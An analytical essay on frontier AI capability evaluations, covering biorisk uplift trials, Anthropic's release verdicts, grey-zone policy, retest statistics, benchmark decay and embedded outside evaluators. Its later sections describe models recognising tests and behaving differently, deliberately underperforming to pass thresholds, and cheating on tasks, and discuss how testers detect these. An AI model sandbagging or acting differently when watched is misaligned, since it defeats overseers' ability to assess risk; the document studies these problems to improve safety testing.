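The Opus 4 trial tested written plans, and someone who can write a good plan may not be able to do the laboratory work. In 2024, Anthropic ran a small laboratory study in which eight people carried out basic procedures. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that the model gave no visible advantage, and that even participants who had only the internet did surprisingly well. By then, the company was co-sponsoring a larger study through the Frontier Model Forum.

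*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. The researchers randomly divided 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, into two groups. One group could use only the internet, and the other could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety classifiers off. Over eight weeks, each participant worked alone in a real laboratory on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody gave them protocols or told them which materials to use.

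Four of the 77 people with models completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without. Those with models did better on cell culture, where 69% succeeded against 55%, and they generally got further through the steps of each task. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that a model makes success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62.

That whole range is below 2.8, so these models would pass under the limit Anthropic used for Opus 4. The comparison is rough, because the ratio is for one typical task and not a weapon. So few people finished the core tasks that only a large effect could have been detected there. With 5 successes in the control group, the other group would have needed about 13 for a statistically significant difference. Novices may also have used the models badly. METR notes that 40% of them never uploaded an image,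 though doing so might have helped with troubleshooting. The result still surprised most experts, and several lowered their estimates of the risk.

The kind of task also matters. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on written questions and computer-based work instead, and found substantial uplift. A developer could therefore reach different verdicts about the same generation of models depending on whether it chose on-screen tasks or laboratory work.

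The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. Developers launched four new frontier models while it was running, and the results came out almost six months after the last session. Such a trial is too slow to use in deciding whether to release a model next month. METR suggests running one about twice a year to check the cheaper tests that developers run on every model, which seems a better use.

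### Claude Opus 4.6: a report that the limit did not require

In February 2026 Anthropic was similarly unsure whether Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed the lower of its two limits for automated research, the ability to replace an entry-level researcher. If a model crossed that limit, the company had to produce a case identifying the main risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explain how it had reduced them. Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the limit, though it found that possibility increasingly hard to rule out.

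Anthropic published a sabotage risk report on Opus 4.6 anyway. It explained that it had promised at the launch of Opus 4.5 to write one for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. The rule was well designed because it fixed both the trigger and the action before Opus 4.6 came out, and because comparing two models is much easier than deciding whether one could replace a researcher. Crossing the limit would have required a case addressing the same kind of risk as the report, so less depended on the doubtful verdict about whether the model had crossed it. But a report doesn't restrain a model, and publishing one is enough only if somebody can act on what it contains.

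Outside review was slower. On May 8, more than two months after Anthropic published its February Risk Report, METR (2026) published a review of the part on automated research, using confidential material from the company. METR found the company's argument inadequate, as described earlier, but Anthropic could use that finding only in later decisions. A developer that wants a review to affect a release has to give reviewers the evidence early enough for them to respond before the release.

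### Claude Mythos 5: below the limit, with protections added

In June 2026 Anthropic released the same underlying model in two forms, Mythos 5 for a small number of vetted partners and Fable 5 for everyone. In its hardest published decision, it judged the model to be below the limit for novel weapons but "near the border".

The limit concerns whether the model could replace scarce specialists, and the strongest evidence that it could came from a harmless exercise. Six biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease. Two of the three non-specialist teams beat all the specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

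This is suggestive, but all six teams had the model, so there is no comparison group to show whether the model made up for the missing expertise or the task needed less expertise than its designers thought. With only six teams, non-specialists would also take the top two places one time in five if they and the specialists were equally good.

In a separate trial, five teams of three planned a catastrophic attack with the model's help. They reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but every plan had critical gaps. Reviewers found that the model carried out plans whose flaws it had already noticed, gave over-optimistic timelines, and rarely came up with new ideas. Anthropic treated weak ideas and poor judgement as the main reasons for classifying the model as below the limit. It acknowledged that it could not test the model's designs in a laboratory.

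Anthropic responded by adding classifiers to Fable 5 that block advanced biology research as well as known dangers. It favoured broad filters over precise ones so that it could launch sooner. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, found the range of biology questions they caught "sometimes comically" broad. This hinders students and researchers, although in Anthropic's own apps a blocked request goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and a weaker answer is better than none. Anthropic also began setting up a programme of vetted access to Mythos 5 for biologists with a legitimate need.

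These measures would protect against misuse by most customers even if the model were over the limit, but they would do less against a government. Anthropic thought a determined and highly capable state could have a significant chance of reaching the unfiltered model, for example by stealing its weights. It rated the overall risk as low, but higher than for any earlier model. The next version, Mythos 5.1, also fell below the limit "with some uncertainty", and Anthropic kept the same biological safeguards.

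Anthropic revised the definition of this limit on May 26, two weeks before it published the verdict. It said the change made the limit track the threat better. That may be true, but changing a limit so late invites the suspicion that the company already knew how the model compared with it.

OpenAI's pause on Astra, described earlier, shows why "cannot rule out" should not count as a pass. The model turned out to be over the threshold. If OpenAI had not paused, it would have spent the 25 days before that verdict working on the model without the protections the limit called for.

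### Whether there is a single line to cross

Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its policy, thinks the idea of one risk line was a mistake. He helped develop such policies in 2023, and writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that their designers imagined a line that a model would cross early enough for serious risk to be prevented, but late enough for a company to persuade governments to act.

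Karnofsky's main example is Opus 4. In May 2025 Anthropic could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low, and more than nine months later it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expects developers to spend long periods in this "grey zone". He argues that a company that stopped work at that point on its own would seem to be raising a false alarm, and that its competitors would carry on.

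The width of the grey zone, the band in which a result is undecided, depends on the standards of proof as well as on the test. Suppose a company must be 95% sure that a model is below the limit before it calls the risk low, and governments must be 95% sure that the model is above it before they act. The band is then 3.3 standard uncertainties wide (2 × 1.645). If governments want to be 99.9% sure, it grows to 4.7. Karnofsky's example is therefore a good argument against expecting one result to satisfy both audiences, but not against limits, since the company can fix the lower edge of the band and commit to acting there.

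Karnofsky also argues that severe consequences distort the assessment. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher limits could have forced Anthropic to pause, perhaps for years, because the required security did not exist. He says he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant capabilities, though he doesn't think the company made unreasonable calls. This is unusually direct testimony from someone inside the process, and it gives outsiders a reason to distrust close verdicts when a lot of money depends on them.

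The rewrite therefore dropped the implied promise to pause. It introduced the Risk Reports and a list of safety goals that Anthropic considers ambitious but achievable.

Critics reply that this removes the commitment along with the pressure. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz argues that the old levels were meant to bind the company, so that it had to either do the expensive thing or admit that it hadn't. The new policy calls for a "strong argument" that a model is safe, and Anthropic judges its own argument. Mowshowitz writes that a company can always convince itself if the release matters enough to it. Williams and Freund add that a pause would have been a credible signal of danger, whereas a report that admits high risk and defends the release anyway will attract less attention. But they doubt that Anthropic would ever have paused, and the old policy had an escape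 clause in case competitors kept going.

The release cases offer some support to both sides. Anthropic protected Fable 5 against use for novel weapons even though it had judged the model to be below that limit, so flexible rules did not lead to inaction. But the protections were manageable and let the launch go ahead, so the case is little evidence of what the company would do if waiting were the only adequate protection.

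Karnofsky's account suggests a compromise. He considers the protections that followed Opus 4 a partial success, and credits the old policy with getting many departments to cooperate on a hard but achievable goal. The demands that distorted the company's judgement were the ones it could not realistically meet. A developer could therefore make a firm promise to take moderate measures, such as filters and vetted access, for any result in the undecided band. It would have less reason to bias its assessment, and outsiders could check whether it had kept the promise. This doesn't settle what a company should do with a model that is clearly over a limit when no adequate safeguards exist. The critics' objection still applies in that case, because a policy that requires only a good argument can't stop a release.

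### Warning levels tied to bottlenecks

A June 2026 proposal, written in response to the verdict on Mythos 5, would keep the existing limits and add warning levels below them. Each level would cover one bottleneck step and commit the developer to particular protections when a model made that step much easier. The triggers would be things a developer can measure, such as how long people take with the model's help or how much they have to correct it.

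The argument for the proposal is that the evidence is imbalanced. To show that a model has crossed the limit for novel weapons, a developer needs evidence about the whole process, which it can't safely or ethically test, but it can argue that the model hasn't crossed the limit by pointing to one step the model seems unable to do. Even honest assessors will therefore tend to conclude that the model hasn't crossed it.

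Suppose a weapon requires six abilities and a model has all of them. Because of weak elicitation, each ability's test misses it 10% of the time, independently of the others. The model will then appear to lack at least one ability 47% of the time (1 − 0.9⁶), and a developer that accepts one missing ability as proof that the model cannot produce the weapon would pass it that often.

A single step that a model cannot complete can be reason enough to clear it, as in the bottleneck tests described earlier, provided that skilled testers have tried hard to get the model through that step and failed. It is a mistake to treat an untested step as a failed one. Among the reasons Anthropic gave for Mythos 5, the weak ideas and poor judgement count as evidence because reviewers observed them. The company's inability to check the designs in a laboratory is a gap in the evidence, so it should widen the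 undecided band rather than support a pass.

The proposed triggers would probably have given conflicting results for Mythos 5. The crop-disease teams did in two days what graders thought would take at least 40, which would set off almost any trigger based on time. But reviewers repeatedly had to make the model revise its plans, so a trigger based on how little correction it needed would probably not have gone off. The proposal includes no numbers and no rule for combining the triggers, and its author leaves the details to experts. Since the protections at this stage are mild, one trigger should be enough to activate them.

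Warning levels would become less useful as models improve. By 2025 Anthropic's models had passed the experts' average of 22% on a multiple-choice virology test, and Mythos 5 scored 56%. Once every new model exceeds a warning level, that level no longer helps a developer choose between models, though it can still justify keeping basic protections in place. Adding more levels would also cause more false alarms, many of which would lead to harmless biology questions being blocked. That would be acceptable if the response were a filter that the company can refine after launch, but it would not justify a long delay.

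Anthropic gave Fable 5 extra protections, but chose them after seeing the results. The proposed warning level would have required them, so its main effect would have been to let people rely on them beforehand.

### Rules for using the band

A developer can easily abuse an undecided band to avoid ever saying that a model has failed. If an undecided result leads to a few filters and a result over the limit leads to a pause, the developer will prefer a very wide band. The developer should therefore fix both edges before testing and justify them from the uncertainty budget and the consequences of each kind of mistake. Any later change to an edge or to the wording of the limit should apply only to models the developer has not yet tested.

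The company also has to name the follow-up action in advance, with a person responsible and a date. Karnofsky's nine months show how long an undecided result can last. The rule should cover what happens if the date passes without an answer. The safe default is to keep treating the model as over the limit, which is roughly what Anthropic did with Opus 4 when it left the safeguards on until it had evidence that it could remove them. If the follow-up is more testing, the model needs those safeguards while the tests run.

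Retests need a limit of their own. Suppose a model is exactly at the capability limit, and the rule gives it a 5% chance of passing. If the developer may test it three times, with fresh tasks each time, and releases it after any pass, the chance of a wrong release is

1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14%

If a model whose true score is exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing each try, it has a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten independent tries. To keep the total chance at 5% over three tries, each try can have only a 1.7% chance of passing the model. This raises k, the number of standard errors by which a passing score must fall below the limit, from 1.645 to 2.12. On a hypothetical 100-task test with a 50% limit, the highest passing score falls from 41.8% to 39.4%.

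Extra tries are not always obvious. Developers get several when they test snapshots of a model during training, and a team that makes a small change after each failure and tests again gets another try each time. Frequent testing does no harm if the rule uses all the results. The developer can pool the scores of one unchanged model, or require every test to be below the limit. Under the second rule, a model at the limit with a 5% chance of passing each test would pass three independent tests about once in 8,000 attempts (0.05³), though many harmless models would fail too.

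This arithmetic does not account for errors that all the tries share. If weak elicitation lowers every score by 10 points, three passes in a row are hardly more reassuring than one. A retest after a close result should therefore change something that could have hidden the capability, such as the tools, the token limit or the team doing the prompting. The developer should also publish how many times it tested the model, including any tests whose results it discarded.

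## Rechecking the evaluation as tests age and models change

A GO gap widens with use, so machine shops regularly check their gauges against a reference piece, such as the steel disk that the Bureau of Indian Standards describes. A laboratory checks the disk with a more accurate instrument. The shop withdraws the gauge for the 25 mm shaft once its gap has worn to 25.003 mm.

Capability tests wear out too, but there is no steel disk to check them against. The developer with the 100 practice machines could use them for years without noticing that a score of 66 no longer means what it did. The closest substitute for the disk is an older model whose abilities people already know well. A rule, written in advance, for when to stop using the test would serve roughly as a wear limit.

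### How a test wears out

SWE-bench Verified gives a model 500 real problems from open-source software projects and checks each fix with hidden tests. OpenAI built it in 2024 with software engineers, who reviewed 1,699 problems from an older benchmark and kept the ones that looked sound. Developers began routinely reporting its scores when they released models. Progress then slowed, with the top score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months.

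OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of the company's models had not reliably solved in 64 tries. Engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Most often, correct fixes failed because the hidden tests required a detail that was not in the problem description, such as a particular function name. Models had also seen some of the answers in training. When OpenAI used one model to question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, each could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of some problems.

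These faults push the score in opposite directions. The 59.4% comes to 82 problems, or 16% of the whole test. If all 82 are impossible, a model that had never seen the answers could score at most about 84%. (*SWE-bench Verified*, a page by Epoch AI, a research group that runs the benchmark itself, gives an earlier estimate that 5–10% of the problems had errors.) Leaked answers let a model exceed that limit, and GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. A few extra points near the top of the scale could therefore reflect memorized answers as easily as skill.

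OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro. The top score on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI later audited the test, estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of its tasks were broken, and withdrew its recommendation. Even a model that solved every sound task would have had to pass about a third of the broken ones to score 80.3%. This is possible partly because some of the broken tasks have tests too lax to catch an incomplete fix.

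On a dangerous-capability test, overly strict grading is more dangerous than a leak because it can clear a model for release that should be held back. Developers have less reason to look for it, though, since finding it may stop a launch, while finding a leak helps a model get cleared. They should therefore audit the tasks a model failed at least as carefully as the ones it solved.

A test can also become too easy. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company's best task-based tests for automated research have saturated, meaning that scores are close to the maximum, and that Anthropic is less confident than before in rating this risk as low. High scores alone don't make a test useless. If the capability limit is a 50% pass rate and every new model scores 98%, the test still works, and it shows that every new model is over the limit. But Anthropic's tasks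 are far easier than its limit, which concerns replacing a whole research staff. A model that failed the tasks would have been clearly below the limit, but one that passes could be on either side, so once every new model passes, the tests can't show whether any of them is over the limit.

Harder tasks take a lot of work to make. METR (2026) noted in its February progress report that the tasks used for its original estimates mostly took people eight hours or less, so it had to build longer ones. Having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of skilled work before anyone tested a model.

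The theoretical model by Bova and colleagues shows what a shortage of hard tests does in the meantime. If tests above a threshold have a constant detection rate of r per point, the chance of noticing that a model is d points over the threshold is

1 − e^(−rd)

At a rate of 0.2, testers have a 63% chance of noticing a model that is 5 points over the threshold. If the rate falls to 0.05 because few tests are hard enough, that chance drops to 22%, and a model has to be 20 points over before the chance is 63% again.

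### A part that can recognise the gauge

The most serious flaw in the comparison with gauges is that a model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently, whereas a shaft is the same thickness whether or not anyone measures it.

Researchers call this evaluation awareness. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, and this was their main disagreement. METR thought it might have weakened Anthropic's alignment assessment, which tests whether a model acts against its developer's intentions. METR also pointed to some minor misbehaviour the assessment had missed.

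It is hard to measure how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. According to Upstox, Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned explicitly about whether it was in training or a test, and generally complied more closely with safety expectations when it suspected a test. Anthropic described this as a "moderate effect", but an uncertainty budget needs a number. In a later set of audits, Anthropic found signs of test recognition in some runs and drew its main case studies from runs where the model didn't mention a test. This only partly addresses the problem, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

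Those findings concern how a model tends to behave. The worry in a capability test is that the model will deliberately underperform, but recognising the test doesn't by itself cause this. A model that recognises a hacking exercise might try harder, or it might decline because it has learned that hacking looks bad.

There is less evidence on deliberate underperformance, and some of it is reassuring. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, METR had an AI system read the model's written reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), this review and OpenAI's answers to a checklist about how far outsiders could trust the results helped METR judge deliberate underperformance unlikely. The same review found many cases of cheating, which raises scores. But reading a model's reasoning works only if the model writes down what it is really doing. In its review of the Opus 4.6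 report, METR recommended deeper investigation of reasoning that disguises a model's aims.

A guard band can't limit this kind of error. On the invented 100-task test, the capability limit is 50% and the guarded threshold is 41.8%. A model that can solve 60% of the tasks but deliberately fails three in ten of those scores 42% on average and passes nearly half the time. A model that can solve 90% would get the same result by failing just over half of the tasks it could solve.

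Lowering the threshold doesn't help with a model that underperforms on purpose, because the model can lower its score too. If the developer moved the threshold to 30%, the model could aim for 29%. A micrometer's error can be bounded because it doesn't depend on the limit or on whether the shaft passes. The error from deliberate underperformance can be as large as the model's whole capability, and a guard band that wide would leave no passing scores.

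A developer also can't reuse the correction from the last model, as it might for weak elicitation, because a more capable model is probably better at recognising tests. The developer therefore has to look for underperformance directly. If there is good reason to suspect underperformance, the result should count as undecided, however low the score.

### Passes that expire

An inspector can assume that a shaft won't grow after it passes, but a model can become more capable after its evaluation, even if its weights don't change, because people build better tools for it. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded the tools, test environment and token limits it uses for SWE-bench Verified and retested key models. Their scores rose significantly, and Epoch's main chart now leaves out results from before the upgrade. Customers can also train some models further, which may add skills that the original testers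 never saw.

A pass should therefore have an expiry date. If the acceptance limit is A, the model scored s, and better tools and training are likely to add g points a month, the pass lasts about

(A − s)/g months

A model that scores 32% on the invented test is 9.8 points below the guarded threshold. If g is 2 points per month, its pass lasts nearly five months. A model that scores 40% gets less than one month, so releasing it without safeguards would hardly be worthwhile. The developer should use a high estimate of g, because a low one would keep the pass in force after the evidence no longer supported it.

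Progress is uneven, so the developer also needs triggers for an early retest. These could include a new tool that raises an older model's score by more than a set amount, a decision to let customers fine-tune the model, or an incident in which a user gets it to do something the testers thought it couldn't. The testing intervals in developers' policies and the EU code help, but if a new tool appears the week after a test, its effect won't be measured until the next scheduled one.

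When a pass expires, the model should return to the undecided band and get that band's safeguards. This works only while the developer controls the model. If the developer has published the weights, the original margin has to cover everything people might add later, so testers should include further training in the first round of tests and set a considerably lower threshold.

### Checks that testers can run

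The developer can keep a frozen copy of an older model and retest it in every round. If the tasks are also the same, any change in its score beyond the variation between runs must come from the tools, settings or grading. With the figures from Miller's example, that variation gives the difference between two single runs of 100 tasks a standard error of 5.8 points. Ten runs in each round would reduce it to 1.8 points, which is small enough to notice a shift of 4 or 5 points.

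A frozen model also helps to reveal leaks, because it can't have learned anything that appeared after its training. Suppose testers write 100 fresh tasks meant to be as hard as the old ones, and get these scores:

| Model | Old tasks | Fresh tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen older model | 40 | 38 |
| New model | 66 | 52 |

The older model scores 2 points lower on the fresh tasks than on the old ones, which suggests that the fresh tasks are slightly harder. The new model scores 14 points lower, so leaked answers may account for about 12 of its points on the old tasks. That estimate has a standard error of about 7 points even if the testers compare the two models task by task, so they would need more tasks before they could confidently blame leaks.

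The frozen model is a poorer reference for checking an evaluation than a steel disk is for checking a gauge, because nobody can measure the model's dangerous abilities more accurately than the evaluation does. A long record of use without serious harm is some evidence that the model lacks those abilities, but its safeguards may have prevented the harm. A developer could get a more definite reference by training a model in a harmless skill, training it to hide that skill, and asking a separate team to find it. If the team can't, its failure to find hidden skills in a real model is only weak evidence that there are none. Finding the skill would be encouraging but not conclusive, because a model that learned on its own to underperform might do so differently.

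Testers can check the evaluation with less effort by planting tasks that are very easy or impossible. Suppose the test includes 20 easy tasks that the previous model solved 98% of the time. A new model that is at least as capable, and performs to its ability, would fail four or more of them less than once in 1,000 tests. If it fails that many, the testers should look for refusals, broken tools or deliberate underperformance. Impossible tasks can reveal inflated scores, because a model that solves one has probably cheated or seen the answer. OpenAI's 31 almost impossible problems served this purpose by accident. Easy tasks may not expose deliberate underperformance if the model can tell them from hard ones, because it could solve the easy ones and hold back on the rest.

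Fresh tasks are the best protection against leaks. OpenAI advises developers to commission original tasks privately, password-protect them, and mark them with distinctive strings of text so that companies can filter the tasks out of training data. Even secret tasks wear out, because testers gradually fit their prompts to them. If testers replace only some of the tasks in each round, they can still compare new scores with old ones. The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers usually write harder variants once a benchmark no longer separates new models from old ones. It would be safer to write them earlier, while the old tasks still work well enough to calibrate the new ones.

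Finally, a second team can repeat the test with its own prompts and tools, without knowing the first team's result. If one team gets 41 and the other 52 on the same tasks, the developer should use 52 unless it finds cheating or a leak, because ordinary elicitation errors nearly always lower the score. Agreement is weaker evidence when both teams work for the developer, since they may share tools, assumptions and a launch date.

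### Evaluators inside the companies

An outside team can check a test properly only if it can see how the company built and ran it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version of a model, shortly before release, comes too late for risks that arise while the company is developing and using it. Within two months, Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies.

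Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, reports that the six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and model architecture. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

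These terms are much better than METR's earlier ones. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain that they worked only from Anthropic's internal Risk Report and that Anthropic had the right to block their review. Anthropic did not block the review or redact anything, but readers had to take its account of its own tests largely on trust.

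The dispute over automated research shows both the value of access and the drawback of redaction. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's public estimate in August was below a factor of 2, but that the private version of its report added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor". A reader of the public version would have thought the result was further from the limit than Anthropic did. In its own assessment in November, METR could list the kinds of important evidence that Anthropic had redacted to avoid helping competitors. Readers therefore know what kinds of evidence are missing, but they still can't check the conclusion.

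OpenAI's terms are tighter. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the agreements OpenAI signed in November with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Mowshowitz welcomes them but thinks they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project, starting in December, that comes closest to recalibrating a gauge. The project's staff will examine how well OpenAI's internal alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and other misbehaviour. They will see models' raw reasoning, but OpenAI will decide whether to grant any requests for further access. OpenAI also approves the staff and can request redactions of non-public information.

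Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full report. The restriction covers a model awaiting a release decision, because that model is still internal. The committee could act on a bad result before launch, but the public would learn of it only afterwards, if at all.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project in which six people will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert their developers' controls. One question is whether a model's reasoning would reveal such an attempt, which bears on whether testers could detect deliberate underperformance. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can't publish anything based on conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can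 usefully report that OpenAI has refused to confirm something. But an employee's casual remark may be the quickest way to learn that a test has stopped working, and OpenAI can delay or prevent its publication.

Both OpenAI projects concern alignment, so they won't establish whether a model is above a capability limit. They are also short, whereas GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. That is closer to how a workshop maintains its gauges. OpenAI's most promising term may be the one that lets Transluce run some of its own evaluations on the models. A buyer of shafts can already check them with its own gauge, and an outside evaluator could similarly use its own secret tasks to check a model against a capability limit.
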